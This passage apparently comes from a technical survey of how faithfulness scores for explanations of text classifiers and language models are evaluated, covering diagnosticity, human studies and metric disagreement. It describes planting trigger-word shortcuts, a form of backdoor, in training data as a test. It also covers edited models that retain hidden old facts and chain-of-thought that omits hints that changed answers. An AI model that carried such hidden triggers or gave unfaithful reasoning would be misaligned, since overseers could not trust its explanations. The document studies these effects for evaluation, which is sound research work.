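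The score in the last row usually gives the explanation and the random numbers the same value, because it can only be 0 or 1 and deleting one word rarely changes the label. These ties make the score useless, but the 8.1% doesn't mean that it favours random numbers the other 92% of the time, because Chan and colleagues counted ties as failures. If a tie earned half a point, the figure would be at most 54%.

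### Is beating random numbers enough?

A diagnosticity of 76.7% means that on a single text, nearly one random explanation in four scores at least as well as a real one. That is too many for judging individual explanations, but it matters less when comparing methods over a dataset, because errors average out. If the texts were independent, a majority vote over 100 of them would almost never favour the random explanations.

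But developers choose between methods like LIME and SHAP, where the difference is much smaller than between LIME and random numbers. The proof about ε limits the error from mislabelled pairs, but not the error from testing a score on easy pairs and then using it on hard ones. This second error shows up in the police film example, where sufficiency and the fraction of tokens both beat guessing by a wide margin on the CNN but put the same four real explanations in nearly opposite orders.

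The test is also partly circular. Word omission gives the top rank to the word whose deletion lowers the probability most. For a one-word list, comprehensiveness is that same drop in probability, so a random ranking can't score higher. LIME also works by deleting words. A high diagnosticity for comprehensiveness therefore partly reflects agreement between deletion tests, and it doesn't show whether deletion reveals the model's reasons.

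A score's diagnosticity also depends on the task. Zhao and Aletras, who used the same definition to test their soft scores, got much lower figures on a different mix of datasets. They found that diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, and that the best attribution method differed from score to score. I would treat the test as a minimum requirement, because passing it rules out very little. Failing it counts against a score unless there is a good explanation, such as ties. Chan and colleagues suggest a stricter version for future work, in which the model is a linear regression and its weights give the right answer.

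### Planting a reason in the training data

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the problem developers face when they don't know the right answer. Four attribution methods were used to explain how BERT classified a film review that contained the name "eastwood". One gave the name the highest importance in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacts to actors' names could not have told from these results whether it did.

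Their remedy is to teach a classifier a shortcut, meaning a simple rule that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The steps are:

1. Invent marker words that don't occur in the data, and choose a rule, such as "marker 0 means negative and marker 1 means positive".
2. Copy some texts, insert markers at random positions, and set the label by the rule, whatever the text says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
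3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain markers.

The classifiers trained on the enlarged data labeled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, which shows that they learned the rule. Those trained on the original data got 50% right, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the texts predicts the label. The markers must therefore be the most important words. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 points at most.

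Real shortcuts can involve several words. Classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. Bastings and colleagues also planted two rules with two markers each. In one, a marker determines the label only if a second special word is present. In the other, the label depends on which of two markers comes first. They also scattered single markers through ordinary texts so that a marker alone would not indicate the label.

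Each attribution method's score is its precision, the share of the planted words that it ranked at the top. If the rule has two words and only one is in the top two, precision is 0.5. The table shows the average precision over the nine combinations of three rules and three datasets (two of film reviews and one of toxic comments). The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

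| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of each word's vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, best settings for each network | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, average of each word's vector | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The plain gradient is nearly perfect on BERT when each word's score is the length of its vector, but poor when the score is the average of the numbers in the vector, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think this is why another team, which used averages, found planted words in only 12–13% of cases. Integrated gradients depend just as heavily on the choice of blank input. On BERT with the word-order rule in short film reviews, precision was 0.71 with a blank input made of masks and 0.14 with one made of padding.

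Methods that did well on an easy rule could do poorly on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the marker in every review in the single-marker IMDB task, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the marker counted only alongside another token. The average gradient did worse than chance on the single-marker task, ranking the marker 152nd on average, compared with 120th for random numbers. Chan and colleagues had counted averaged gradients among their "faithful" explanations, so some of their pairs may have had the wrong label, although they did not test an LSTM.

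### What planted words imply for deletion scores

Bastings and colleagues did not calculate deletion scores, but their results matter to anyone who uses those scores to choose an attribution method. The best method for BERT was second to last on the LSTM, which shows that the choice doesn't transfer between networks. The retraining tests by Madsen and colleagues show the same thing.

Choosing a method by its deletion score might rule out the one that is best at finding shortcuts. This version of the gradient scores each word by the length of a vector, which is never negative, so it can't separate words that support the answer from words that count against it. In "Great movie for a great nap!", it might rank "nap" near the top. Deleting "nap" would probably make the classifier more confident that the review is positive, which lowers comprehensiveness. But a developer looking for faults would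 want to see every word that moves the output. On ERASER's film review classifier, LIME had a higher comprehensiveness than the gradient, the reverse of their order on BERT's planted words. This is only a hint of the conflict, because the classifiers differ.

Planted words could also test the deletion scores, and working through such a test on paper shows two weaknesses. The first is redundancy, as with "repulsive" and "disgusting". If a negative review contains the marker for "negative", the classifier can still use the rest of the review after the marker is deleted, so the correct one-word list gets a comprehensiveness near zero. Because the rule sets the labels without regard to the text, this would happen in about half the examples from a balanced dataset. Bastings and colleagues built a second test set that is better for testing deletion scores, because its markers always contradict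 the reviews.

The other weakness appears with two-word rules. Deleting either marker breaks the rule, so a list with one marker gets about the same comprehensiveness score as a list with both. Sufficiency distinguishes the two lists, because one marker alone gives no information about the label, and this is a good reason to report both scores.

A method that passes Bastings and colleagues' test can find the kind of decisive word or pair of words they planted, at least in the network they tested. Evidence in natural text is rarely so concentrated. In a film review it is spread over many words of middling importance, and the test has no right answer for how to rank words below the planted ones. The planted words were also new to the vocabulary, which may make their gradients unusual, and each result comes from a single training run. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a method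 that misses a word which alone decides the label is unlikely to do better with subtler evidence.

### Changing what a language model believes

Large language models usually give explanations in sentences, and retraining one to plant a shortcut takes a lot of compute. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edit facts in the model. They ask "Is Rihanna a singer?" of two versions, one with her occupation changed to researcher and the other with it changed to lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. For the first version, a good score should rate it higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".

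Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs a score gets right, with a tie counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The two explanations in each pair are harder to tell apart than those in Chan and colleagues' pairs, because both are fluent and they differ by only a word or two.

Fact-checking questions like the one about Rihanna are the simplest of four tasks. In object counting, the model counts how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit, after an edit that may turn the dog into a fruit and the apple into an animal, so the answer is two either way. Multi-hop questions, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, require several facts. In the analogy task, Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France, either because Athens and Paris are both capitals or merely because they are both cities.

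Most of the scores work on reasoning that the model reads before it answers. They damage the reasoning and measure how much the probability of the answer falls:

- **Early Answering** keeps only the first third of the text.
- **Filler Tokens** replaces every character with three dots.
- **Adding Mistakes** swaps a word for its opposite.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the text, and here a smaller fall is better.

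Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps a smaller language model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It works whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) first, then Gemma 2 (9 billion).

| Score | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop |
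|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation first | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
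| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler Tokens was the only score significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. CC-SHAP was close to guessing almost everywhere. One likely reason is that it averages over all the words of an explanation, and the two explanations share nearly all of them. On analogies, CC-SHAP got 0.318 with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that the edits for that task mostly failed, so neither figure means much.

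### Why the winning score wins

Filler Tokens did even better when Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole explanation with a single group of three dots. On fact-checking with Qwen, it rose from 0.828 to 0.948. The formula suggests why:

score = P(answer | explanation) − P(answer | dots)

With a single group of dots, the second term is the same for both explanations, so it cancels out of the comparison. For example, if the researcher version of the model gives "no" a probability of 0.96 after the researcher explanation, 0.90 after the lawyer explanation and 0.70 after the dots, the scores are 0.26 and 0.20. Changing the probability after the dots would shift both scores equally, so the test shows only which explanation makes the model more confident. When every character is replaced with a group of dots, explanations of different lengths produce different strings, which adds noise.

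The success of Filler Tokens is less impressive because, in the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model by putting the new fact in the prompt, not by altering its weights. An explanation that repeats the prompt will naturally make the model more confident than one that contradicts it. Filler Tokens can evidently detect that kind of contradiction, but an explanation could agree with the prompt and raise the model's confidence without giving the real reason for the answer.

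The result also depends on details of the set-up, as the fact-checking scores for Qwen show.

| Set-up | Filler Tokens | CC-SHAP, answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt, explanation written for the test | 0.828 | 0.554 |
| Fact edited into the weights | 0.498 | 0.541 |
| Explanation written by the model itself | 0.485 | 0.562 |
| Version of the model trained to follow instructions | 0.578 | Not tested |
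| The same with 72 billion parameters | 0.538 | Not tested |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference overall, because the differences were not significant outside fact-checking. But on fact-checking, the task where prompt edits worked best, the leading score did no better than guessing. The edits could be the cause rather than the score, since editing the weights worked much less well on this task. A similar doubt applies to explanations written by the model, which may not mention the edited fact at all. In that case, neither explanation in the pair is clearly the faithful one.

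Results did not improve steadily with model size. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, Filler Tokens rose from 0.663 to 0.903 on object counting but fell from 0.934 to 0.218 on analogies. CC-SHAP was too slow to include.

### Did the edit change the reasoning?

This design is valid only if the edited fact is the model's actual reason. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. It did for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, presumably because the edits didn't override what the models had already learned about famous capitals.

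Low perplexity is weak evidence. A sentence that repeats the prompt will have low perplexity even if the model ignores the fact when it answers. Fact-checking gives stronger evidence. An unedited model would say that Rihanna is a singer, so if the model answers "no" when asked whether she is, the edit had an effect. In object counting and multi-hop questions, the right answer is the same with or without the edit, so a right answer doesn't show whether the model used the edit.

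One of Zaman and Srivastava's examples shows how this can go wrong. The question is whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book, and the supposedly faithful explanation is that Wodehouse died decades before it came out. But the model gave "yes" the higher probability, 0.59, so an argument for "no" can hardly be the reason for its answer.

Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that models whose weights have been edited to replace a fact can pass the standard tests almost perfectly and still be prone to producing the original fact. Such a model contains both the old knowledge and the new, so a tester can't assume which one produced a given answer.

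*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a way to check this directly. The model first fills in an intermediate structure from which a fixed rule determines the decision, as a completed checklist might determine a grade. The tester checks whether the model's decision matches the rule, then alters the structure and checks whether the decision changes to match. A model that passes only the first check may have reached its decision from the input without using the structure. The same two-step check would suit edited facts. The tester would change the fact so that the right answer changes too, and keep only the questions where the model's answer changes to match.

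### From sentences to keywords

Zaman and Srivastava's pairs can't be turned directly into keyword lists. With the new fact in the prompt, the faithful list would include "researcher" and the unfaithful one "lawyer". Because "lawyer" appears nowhere in the input, a program could reject the unfaithful list without running the model. A useful pair would need two words from the text, only one of which the model relies on, and planted shortcuts provide that more cleanly.

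Scores based on probabilities again generally did better than scores based on changed labels. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced Filler Tokens to a yes-or-no test of whether the answer changed, its result on fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.828 to 0.500. The same change lowered Early Answering from 0.756 to 0.496. The exception was Paraphrasing, whose yes-or-no version did better on three of the four tasks. For attributions, Chan and colleagues found that both scores based on changed labels did worse than comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Studies of self-explanations that count changed labels, such as the one by Fayyaz and colleagues, may therefore miss real differences between keyword lists.

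CC-SHAP's weak results carry over less clearly to keyword lists. A keyword list has no filler words to dilute the average, so agreement with attributions might separate good lists from bad ones better than it does for sentences. None of these studies tested this, so there is no evidence yet from cases with known answers that a high agreement score indicates a good list.

A 2026 dispute concerns whether an explanation is unfaithful if it omits a planted hint. Some tests add a hint to the prompt, confirm that it changed the answer, and count the model's written reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, since any short account of a large computation must leave things out. They also report that, in some models, other scores rated more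 than half of the explanations that failed such tests as faithful. That evidence depends on the reliability of the other scores, which also have problems when tested against known answers. The argument about incompleteness is sound for prose but weaker for a ranked keyword list. If one planted word decides the label, a list that ranks five other words above it is wrong about the order, not just incomplete.

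Planted words also can't represent reasons that no single word carries, such as an applicant's gender or experience. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues extend testing to such concepts by constructing pairs of texts that serve as a reference for how much a concept affects the model's output. Earlier benchmarks relied on people to rewrite the texts, which is expensive and gives only an approximate reference. A comparable test for keywords would change "she" to "he" throughout a job application and check whether the changed words rank high exactly when the model's decision changes.

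## Comparing the scores with human judgement

Planted words and edited facts give a tester a known answer, but only for a model altered for the purpose. To check a score on an ordinary model, researchers usually compare it with human judgements. The task given to people determines what the comparison can show, and studies have used three quite different tasks.

| What people do | What it captures | Scores it could validate |
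|---|---|---|
| Mark the words that justify a label | The reasons people would give | Substitutes for human highlights, such as a language model's word rankings |
| Rate how convincing an explanation is | Plausibility | Overlap with human highlights, cosine similarity with an expert's explanation, EmbCos |
| Predict the model's output | Simulatability | Deletion scores and other faithfulness scores, but only in part |

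An overlap score such as token F1 can be validated against people's ratings but not against the words they marked, because the score is already calculated from those words. The EmbCos and MExGen studies collected ratings.

Only the prediction task has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is still an imperfect check of faithfulness, because people have to understand a list before it can help them, and a list can reveal the answer without being faithful, much like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

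### A faithful explanation that people reject

Disagreement with people does not by itself refute a faithfulness score or the explanation it favours. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) uses classifiers for which the faithful explanation is known, because they are logistic regression models whose weights show exactly how much each feature added to the total. The features are word patterns, such as "nothing" followed by a positive word.

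Online workers judged which class each phrase was evidence for, using phrases that matched a pattern in 500 confident predictions on each of two tasks. Five workers rated each phrase on a scale from −2 to 2. The correlation between the patterns' true contributions and the workers' ratings was 0.53 for clothing reviews and −0.02 for text messages, which the classifier sorted into spam and ordinary messages.

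The contributions are equally exact in both tasks, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for the second figure. The workers had trouble with the question itself, because words like "mobile", "win" and "call" occur in both kinds of message and it is hard to tell which kind they suggest without the context. The workers also agreed little with each other on the messages. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12 there and 0.36 on the reviews.

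### Guessing a text classifier's output

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) is the most direct test of deletion scores on text. A small neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as coming from a Christian or an atheist group. Online workers saw a text with its 10 or 20 most important words highlighted and guessed how the network had classified it. Nguyen told them in the instructions that the network made mistakes, and deliberately included many texts it had misclassified. 445 workers made 8,100 guesses about the reviews, and 406 workers made 7,200 about the posts.

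The table compares the workers' accuracy with AOPC, the average fall in probability as the top ten words disappear one by one.

| Words chosen by | Reviews: AOPC | Reviews: correct guesses | Posts: AOPC | Posts: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.01 | 52% | 0.01 | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 0.21 | 80% | 0.13 | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 0.24 | 85% | 0.14 | 76% |
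| Plain gradient | 0.24 | 85% | 0.14 | 79% |
| Word omission | 0.24 | 87% | 0.14 | 74% |

For whole methods, the score and the workers broadly agree. Random words are far behind, and on the reviews LIME does worse with few altered copies than with many. The other three methods' AOPC scores are too close to help choose between them. As in the diagnosticity test by Chan and colleagues, the score can distinguish explanations from random words, but whether it can rank closely matched methods remains open.

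Agreement is much weaker for individual explanations. Nguyen took the share of workers who guessed each case correctly and calculated its rank correlation with AOPC, separately for right and wrong predictions. (For the posts, "positive" is just a name for one of the two groups.)

| The network's prediction | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Negative, correct | 0.15 | −0.03 |
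| Positive, wrong | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Negative, wrong | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but most of them are weak, and −0.16 means that people did slightly worse on the explanations with better scores. The other deletion score, the share of words that must be deleted before the label changes, did no better. Its correlations should be negative, and they were between −0.08 and −0.28 except for correct predictions on posts, where the sign was again wrong.

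### Why the correlations were so low

The correlation is weak partly because the human judgements are noisy. Only five workers judged each explanation, so its accuracy could take just six values, and one careless worker could change it by 20 percentage points. Such noise pushes any correlation towards zero.

Workers could also ignore the highlights and guess from the text, which often worked when the network was right. For one of the two groups of posts, workers guessed 66% of the network's correct predictions with ten random words highlighted and 65% with the ten words chosen by word omission. When the network was wrong, the text misled them and only the highlights could help, which is probably why the correlations are higher for wrong predictions. A new study of this kind should use mostly wrong predictions.

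When the network is very confident, deleting ten words changes little, so even a good list gets a low AOPC. On the film reviews, the correlation between confidence and AOPC was between −0.87 and −0.90 for every method except random choice. But people found confident predictions easier to guess, so confidence hides some of the relation between AOPC and human accuracy. Nguyen therefore fitted a regression for the film reviews that held confidence and the type of prediction constant. In it, a rise of 0.1 in AOPC went with about five more correct guesses in a hundred, though all the factors together explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy.

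Some highlights were probably faithful but still useless to the workers. The network wrongly rated one film review as positive, and the highlighted words included "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". It had learned from its training data to associate the two names with good reviews. Most workers guessed wrong. In another case, the network was confident that a post from the atheist group was Christian, and deleting a few words changed its answer. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary", all more common in the Christian group. The workers read the post, saw that an atheist had written it and guessed accordingly. A developer who could look up how often each word occurred in each category would have understood both lists, so the workers failed because they lacked that information.

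Nguyen's last experiment avoids many of these problems by making the same word lists worse in steps. It starts with the ten words the gradient ranked highest in each film review and replaces some with random words.

| Words replaced, out of ten | AOPC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 65% |

Both columns fall at every step. This is better evidence for deletion scores than the correlations are, because the reviews, the network and its confidence stay the same. AOPC falls when a list is damaged in ways that also make it less useful to people, but this does not show that AOPC can be used to choose between two undamaged lists.

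### Two studies of images

Studies of images have been less favourable to automatic scores. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, masked photographs of angry and happy faces, leaving only the most important 5% to 60% of the pixels. They compared how well 62 people and the model recognised the emotion. People did best with the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, and worst with those chosen by the plain gradient. The model's accuracy did not clearly rank the methods.

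Biessmann and Refiano describe the two kinds of score as uncorrelated, but they report no correlation coefficient, and a coefficient based on only three methods would mean little. More importantly, the participants named the emotion in the photograph and did not predict the model's answer. A method that traced the outlines of the face would probably have done well, whatever the model relied on. The study therefore shows that a deletion score does not predict which explanations leave a picture recognisable, which is not a reason to avoid using the score to measure faithfulness.

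In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 participants study examples with explanations, then predict the model's answers to new pictures without explanations. The explanations therefore could not give the answer away, as they could in Nguyen's study. Across six attribution methods, the relation between a deletion score and usefulness was weak and possibly inverse. No method helped on pictures of two similar kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heat map shows which part of a picture the model used but not which feature mattered there, such as whether the ears were pointed or round. Keywords have less of this problem because a highlighted word is itself the evidence, so the result may not carry over to text.

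The relation between automatic scores and human judgement may also change from one dataset to the next. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares seven automatic scores for counterfactual explanations with human ratings. On one dataset, several scores had moderate to strong negative correlations with the ratings. On another, three scores had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 with several of the ratings. This reversal is a good reason to repeat any human check on the data one plans to use, although the scores were not for keyword explanations.

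### When a language model does the predicting

Thousands of human guesses are expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly have a language model make them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and no human predictors. Three small open models each answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair, once given only its answer to the first question and once given an explanation of that answer as well. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

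| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word, by attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, by attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation the model wrote after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

MExGen produced the attributions in both cases, but a sentence helped a great deal and a word hardly at all. Naming three words instead of one made little difference. The poor result for keywords may partly reflect how hard the test is. A word that accounts for the answer to one question may not matter for the next, even if it is exactly the word the model used. Nguyen's workers had an easier task, because they guessed the same output that the highlights explained.

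The success of the written reasoning calls for similar caution. Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's responses. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so most of its value came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer when the Eastern one was founded. Any careful reader could have supplied the same hint. Explanations from another model are a useful control in any prediction test, since whatever they add cannot be specific to the model under study.

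Hong and Roth leave open how closely GPT-5-mini's predictions match people's. DeepSeek-R1, a second language model, produced a similar pattern for Llama's explanations, but two language models may well share tendencies that people lack. In another test, a smaller model was trained on the explanations, and only the written reasoning consistently improved its performance. The advantage of sentences over words may therefore depend on which person or model makes the predictions.

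### Can one property improve without the other?

The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares single highlighted words with linked pairs of phrases, such as a phrase in a claim and the matching phrase in the evidence. Single words scored best on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. The phrase pairs did better on most other properties and agreed closely with human annotations, but their comprehensiveness was low. A developer who switched from words to phrase pairs would probably see plausibility rise and comprehensiveness fall.

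The thesis reports a similar conflict for written explanations of why a fact-checking model is uncertain. Steering the model's attention towards the relevant phrases produced explanations that scored higher on faithfulness, but people rated the explanations as more helpful when the prompt only mentioned those phrases.

It also makes the broader point that plausibility and faithfulness scores need not improve together, based on a manual reading of the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Training a model to do better on some faithfulness scores made its reasoning visibly more consistent with its answers, while training on others made changes a reader would barely notice. This is weak evidence about keywords, for which the comparison of words and phrase pairs is more relevant.

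Faithfulness and plausibility can also improve together. Another method in the same thesis uses highlighted words to guide written explanations, which made the explanations more faithful, and people liked them slightly better than before. A developer who has improved one score still has to measure the other, because it may have risen or fallen.

### Experts and lay raters

All these comparisons treat human judgement as a fixed standard, but people's judgements differ, and some of the differences are systematic. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked 9 experts and 11 lay people to rate answers to 20 questions about two models, one for approving loans and one for assessing diabetes risk. The raters saw two answers to each question, one from a fixed template and one from a language model.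 Both answers drew on the same explanation, such as a set of SHAP values, which the raters were also meant to see. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay raters: template | Lay raters: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |

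The experts rated the language model's answers as less accurate than the templates, and the difference is statistically significant. The lay raters rated the model's answers as more accurate, but that difference is not significant (p = 0.42), so it is safer to assume they noticed no difference.

The language model sometimes misread which direction in a SHAP chart counted in favour of the prediction. For answers about SHAP values, experts gave the templates an average correctness score of 4.55 and the language model 2.35. Lay raters also scored the language model lower on these answers, at 3.29 compared with 3.91 for the templates, but they still preferred its version overall.

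The experts rated the language model's answers as more plausible than the templates but less accurate, so a plausibility rating can't replace checking the facts, even when it comes from an expert.

The study is small, and a technical fault hid the SHAP charts from some participants. Agreement on factual correctness was also close to zero. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.02 for the experts and 0.04 for the lay raters, although Feustel and colleagues calculated it only for the three raters in each group who agreed most. For plausibility, alpha was 0.34 for the experts and 0.38 for the lay raters. No automatic score could match individual ratings of correctness this inconsistent, so a low correlation with them would not measure the score's quality. A validation study should therefore report who its raters are and how well they agree.

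### A task that people cannot do

On some tasks, human highlights are not a usable standard. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained classifiers to separate genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, but left this task out of their comparison with human judgement. In an earlier study they cite, people were right only about 55% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

One of their classifiers, which gives each word a weight much as logistic regression does, was right on 89% of the reviews. For one genuine review, it counted "floor", "bathroom" and "breakfast" as evidence of honesty, and "chicago", "hotel", "my" and "of" as evidence of deception. Perhaps people who invent a stay can name the city but have little to say about the bathroom. Few annotators would have marked "my" or "of". Highlights from people who can barely do the task reflect popular ideas about lying, and an overlap score based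 on them would be higher for keyword lists that repeat those ideas.

Researchers can easily check whether annotators can classify the texts by having them label each one before marking any words. If their labels are hardly better than chance, researchers should not use their highlights to grade a classifier's keywords. People can still do the task of predicting the classifier's output, because it requires them to learn what the classifier does, not to judge whether a review is honest.

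### GPT-4 in place of the annotators

Even where people can do the task, ranking every word of every text is tedious. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) gave GPT-4 a text and a label and had it rank the words by how much they contributed to that label. They treated GPT-4's rankings as the human explanation and compared six attribution methods against these rankings on film reviews, requests to a voice assistant and newsgroup posts.

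Lu and Ma first compared GPT-4's word rankings with those of one researcher in language processing. The average rank correlation was 0.71 on one set of 83 film review sentences and 0.77 on another of 74, and 0.86 and 0.83 on two sets of 86 requests. This is decent support for using GPT-4 on short, everyday sentences. Some of the agreement may be easy to achieve, though, since anyone would rank "the" and "will" below "enjoy". Lu and Ma report no such check for the newsgroup posts, which are longer and for which GPT-4 listed only the most important words.

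The check used only one researcher, so it cannot show how much people differ, or whether GPT-4's choices resemble those of people in general or only this person's. It also does not cover specialist texts, where a doctor's choice of words might differ from both GPT-4's and the researcher's. If the keywords under test came from GPT-4 or a closely related model, a high score might only mean that the models tend to choose similar words.

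Lu and Ma conclude that a method can be both faithful and plausible, because Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) and LIME did well on both measures. Their evidence on faithfulness is fairly strong. On the newsgroup posts with BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.89 for Shapley values and 0.69 for LIME, compared with 0.13 to 0.44 for the other four methods. The evidence on plausibility is weaker. The methods' rankings of all the words in a text correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. On the two sets of short texts, Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, but those texts average only seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would share roughly 45% to 55% with GPT-4's four.

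Deleting the words GPT-4 chose from the newsgroup posts gave a comprehensiveness of 0.58, higher than the attention and gradient methods, even though GPT-4 had no access to the classifier. Guessing which words matter for the task can evidently produce a good deletion score when a classifier relies on the obvious words. Guessing would be less likely to work on posts the classifier mislabels, which Lu and Ma do not examine separately.

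Anyone who wants to use a language model this way should have at least two people rank the same sample of texts. If their rankings correlate at 0.75 with each other, a model that reaches 0.71 with each of them is nearly as good as another annotator. If their rankings correlate at 0.95, a model that reaches 0.71 is a poor replacement for a human annotator.

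## Credit denial notices: choosing among faithfulness scores that disagree

Human judgement is an expensive and imperfect check on faithfulness, so developers often calculate several automatic scores and hope that they agree. When the scores disagree, the choice of score partly determines which explanation looks faithful. This choice matters a great deal in credit decisions because US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and different scores can support different reasons.

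### How much the scores disagree

Some early evidence comes from images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes and explained its outputs with four attribution methods. As a control, they added an edge detector, which ignores the network. They then calculated two versions of AOPC. One version perturbs the most important pixels first, as usual. The other starts with the least important, so a good explanation keeps the network's confidence high.

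The two versions ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. SHAP and gradient times input did best when the most important pixels were changed first. When the least important pixels were changed first, the edge detector was among the best and gradient times input came last. This is partly because SHAP and gradient times input give negative values to pixels that count against the answer, and the second version changed those pixels first.

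Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each score ranked the methods in the same order on every photograph. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures this agreement, never exceeded 0.48, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. This result is ambiguous because the most faithful method may really differ from one photograph to the next. They tested only one network on one task, and they present their findings as an illustration of what can go wrong.

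Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, studied tables of data, including credit records and counts of words in emails. The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, compared three scores:

- **PGI** (prediction gap on important features) changes the top k features at random and measures how far the output moves.
- **Ablation** changes the features in order of importance and records how the model's performance falls.
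- **Bottleneck distance** compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets.

Barr and colleagues found little consensus. However, in their list of the three best explanations for each of five datasets, PGI and ablation have the same explanations in the same order. Bottleneck distance shares only 4 of its 15 top-three explanations with them. Unless the list contains an error, much of the disagreement about the best explanations comes from bottleneck distance. As Barr and colleagues point out, this score only identifies the explanations most like the rest, so if most candidates are bad, the one it ranks best will probably be bad too.

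PGI also has problems. On the email data, one of the five explanations scored best for k up to 11 features, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41. With one kind of random change, random numbers scored better on PGI than a real explanation.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) provides a more recent example, using explanations written in sentences. Two yes-or-no faithfulness scores disagreed on 48% of the explanations for one set of questions, averaged over four language models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

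### Two scores that grade the numbers

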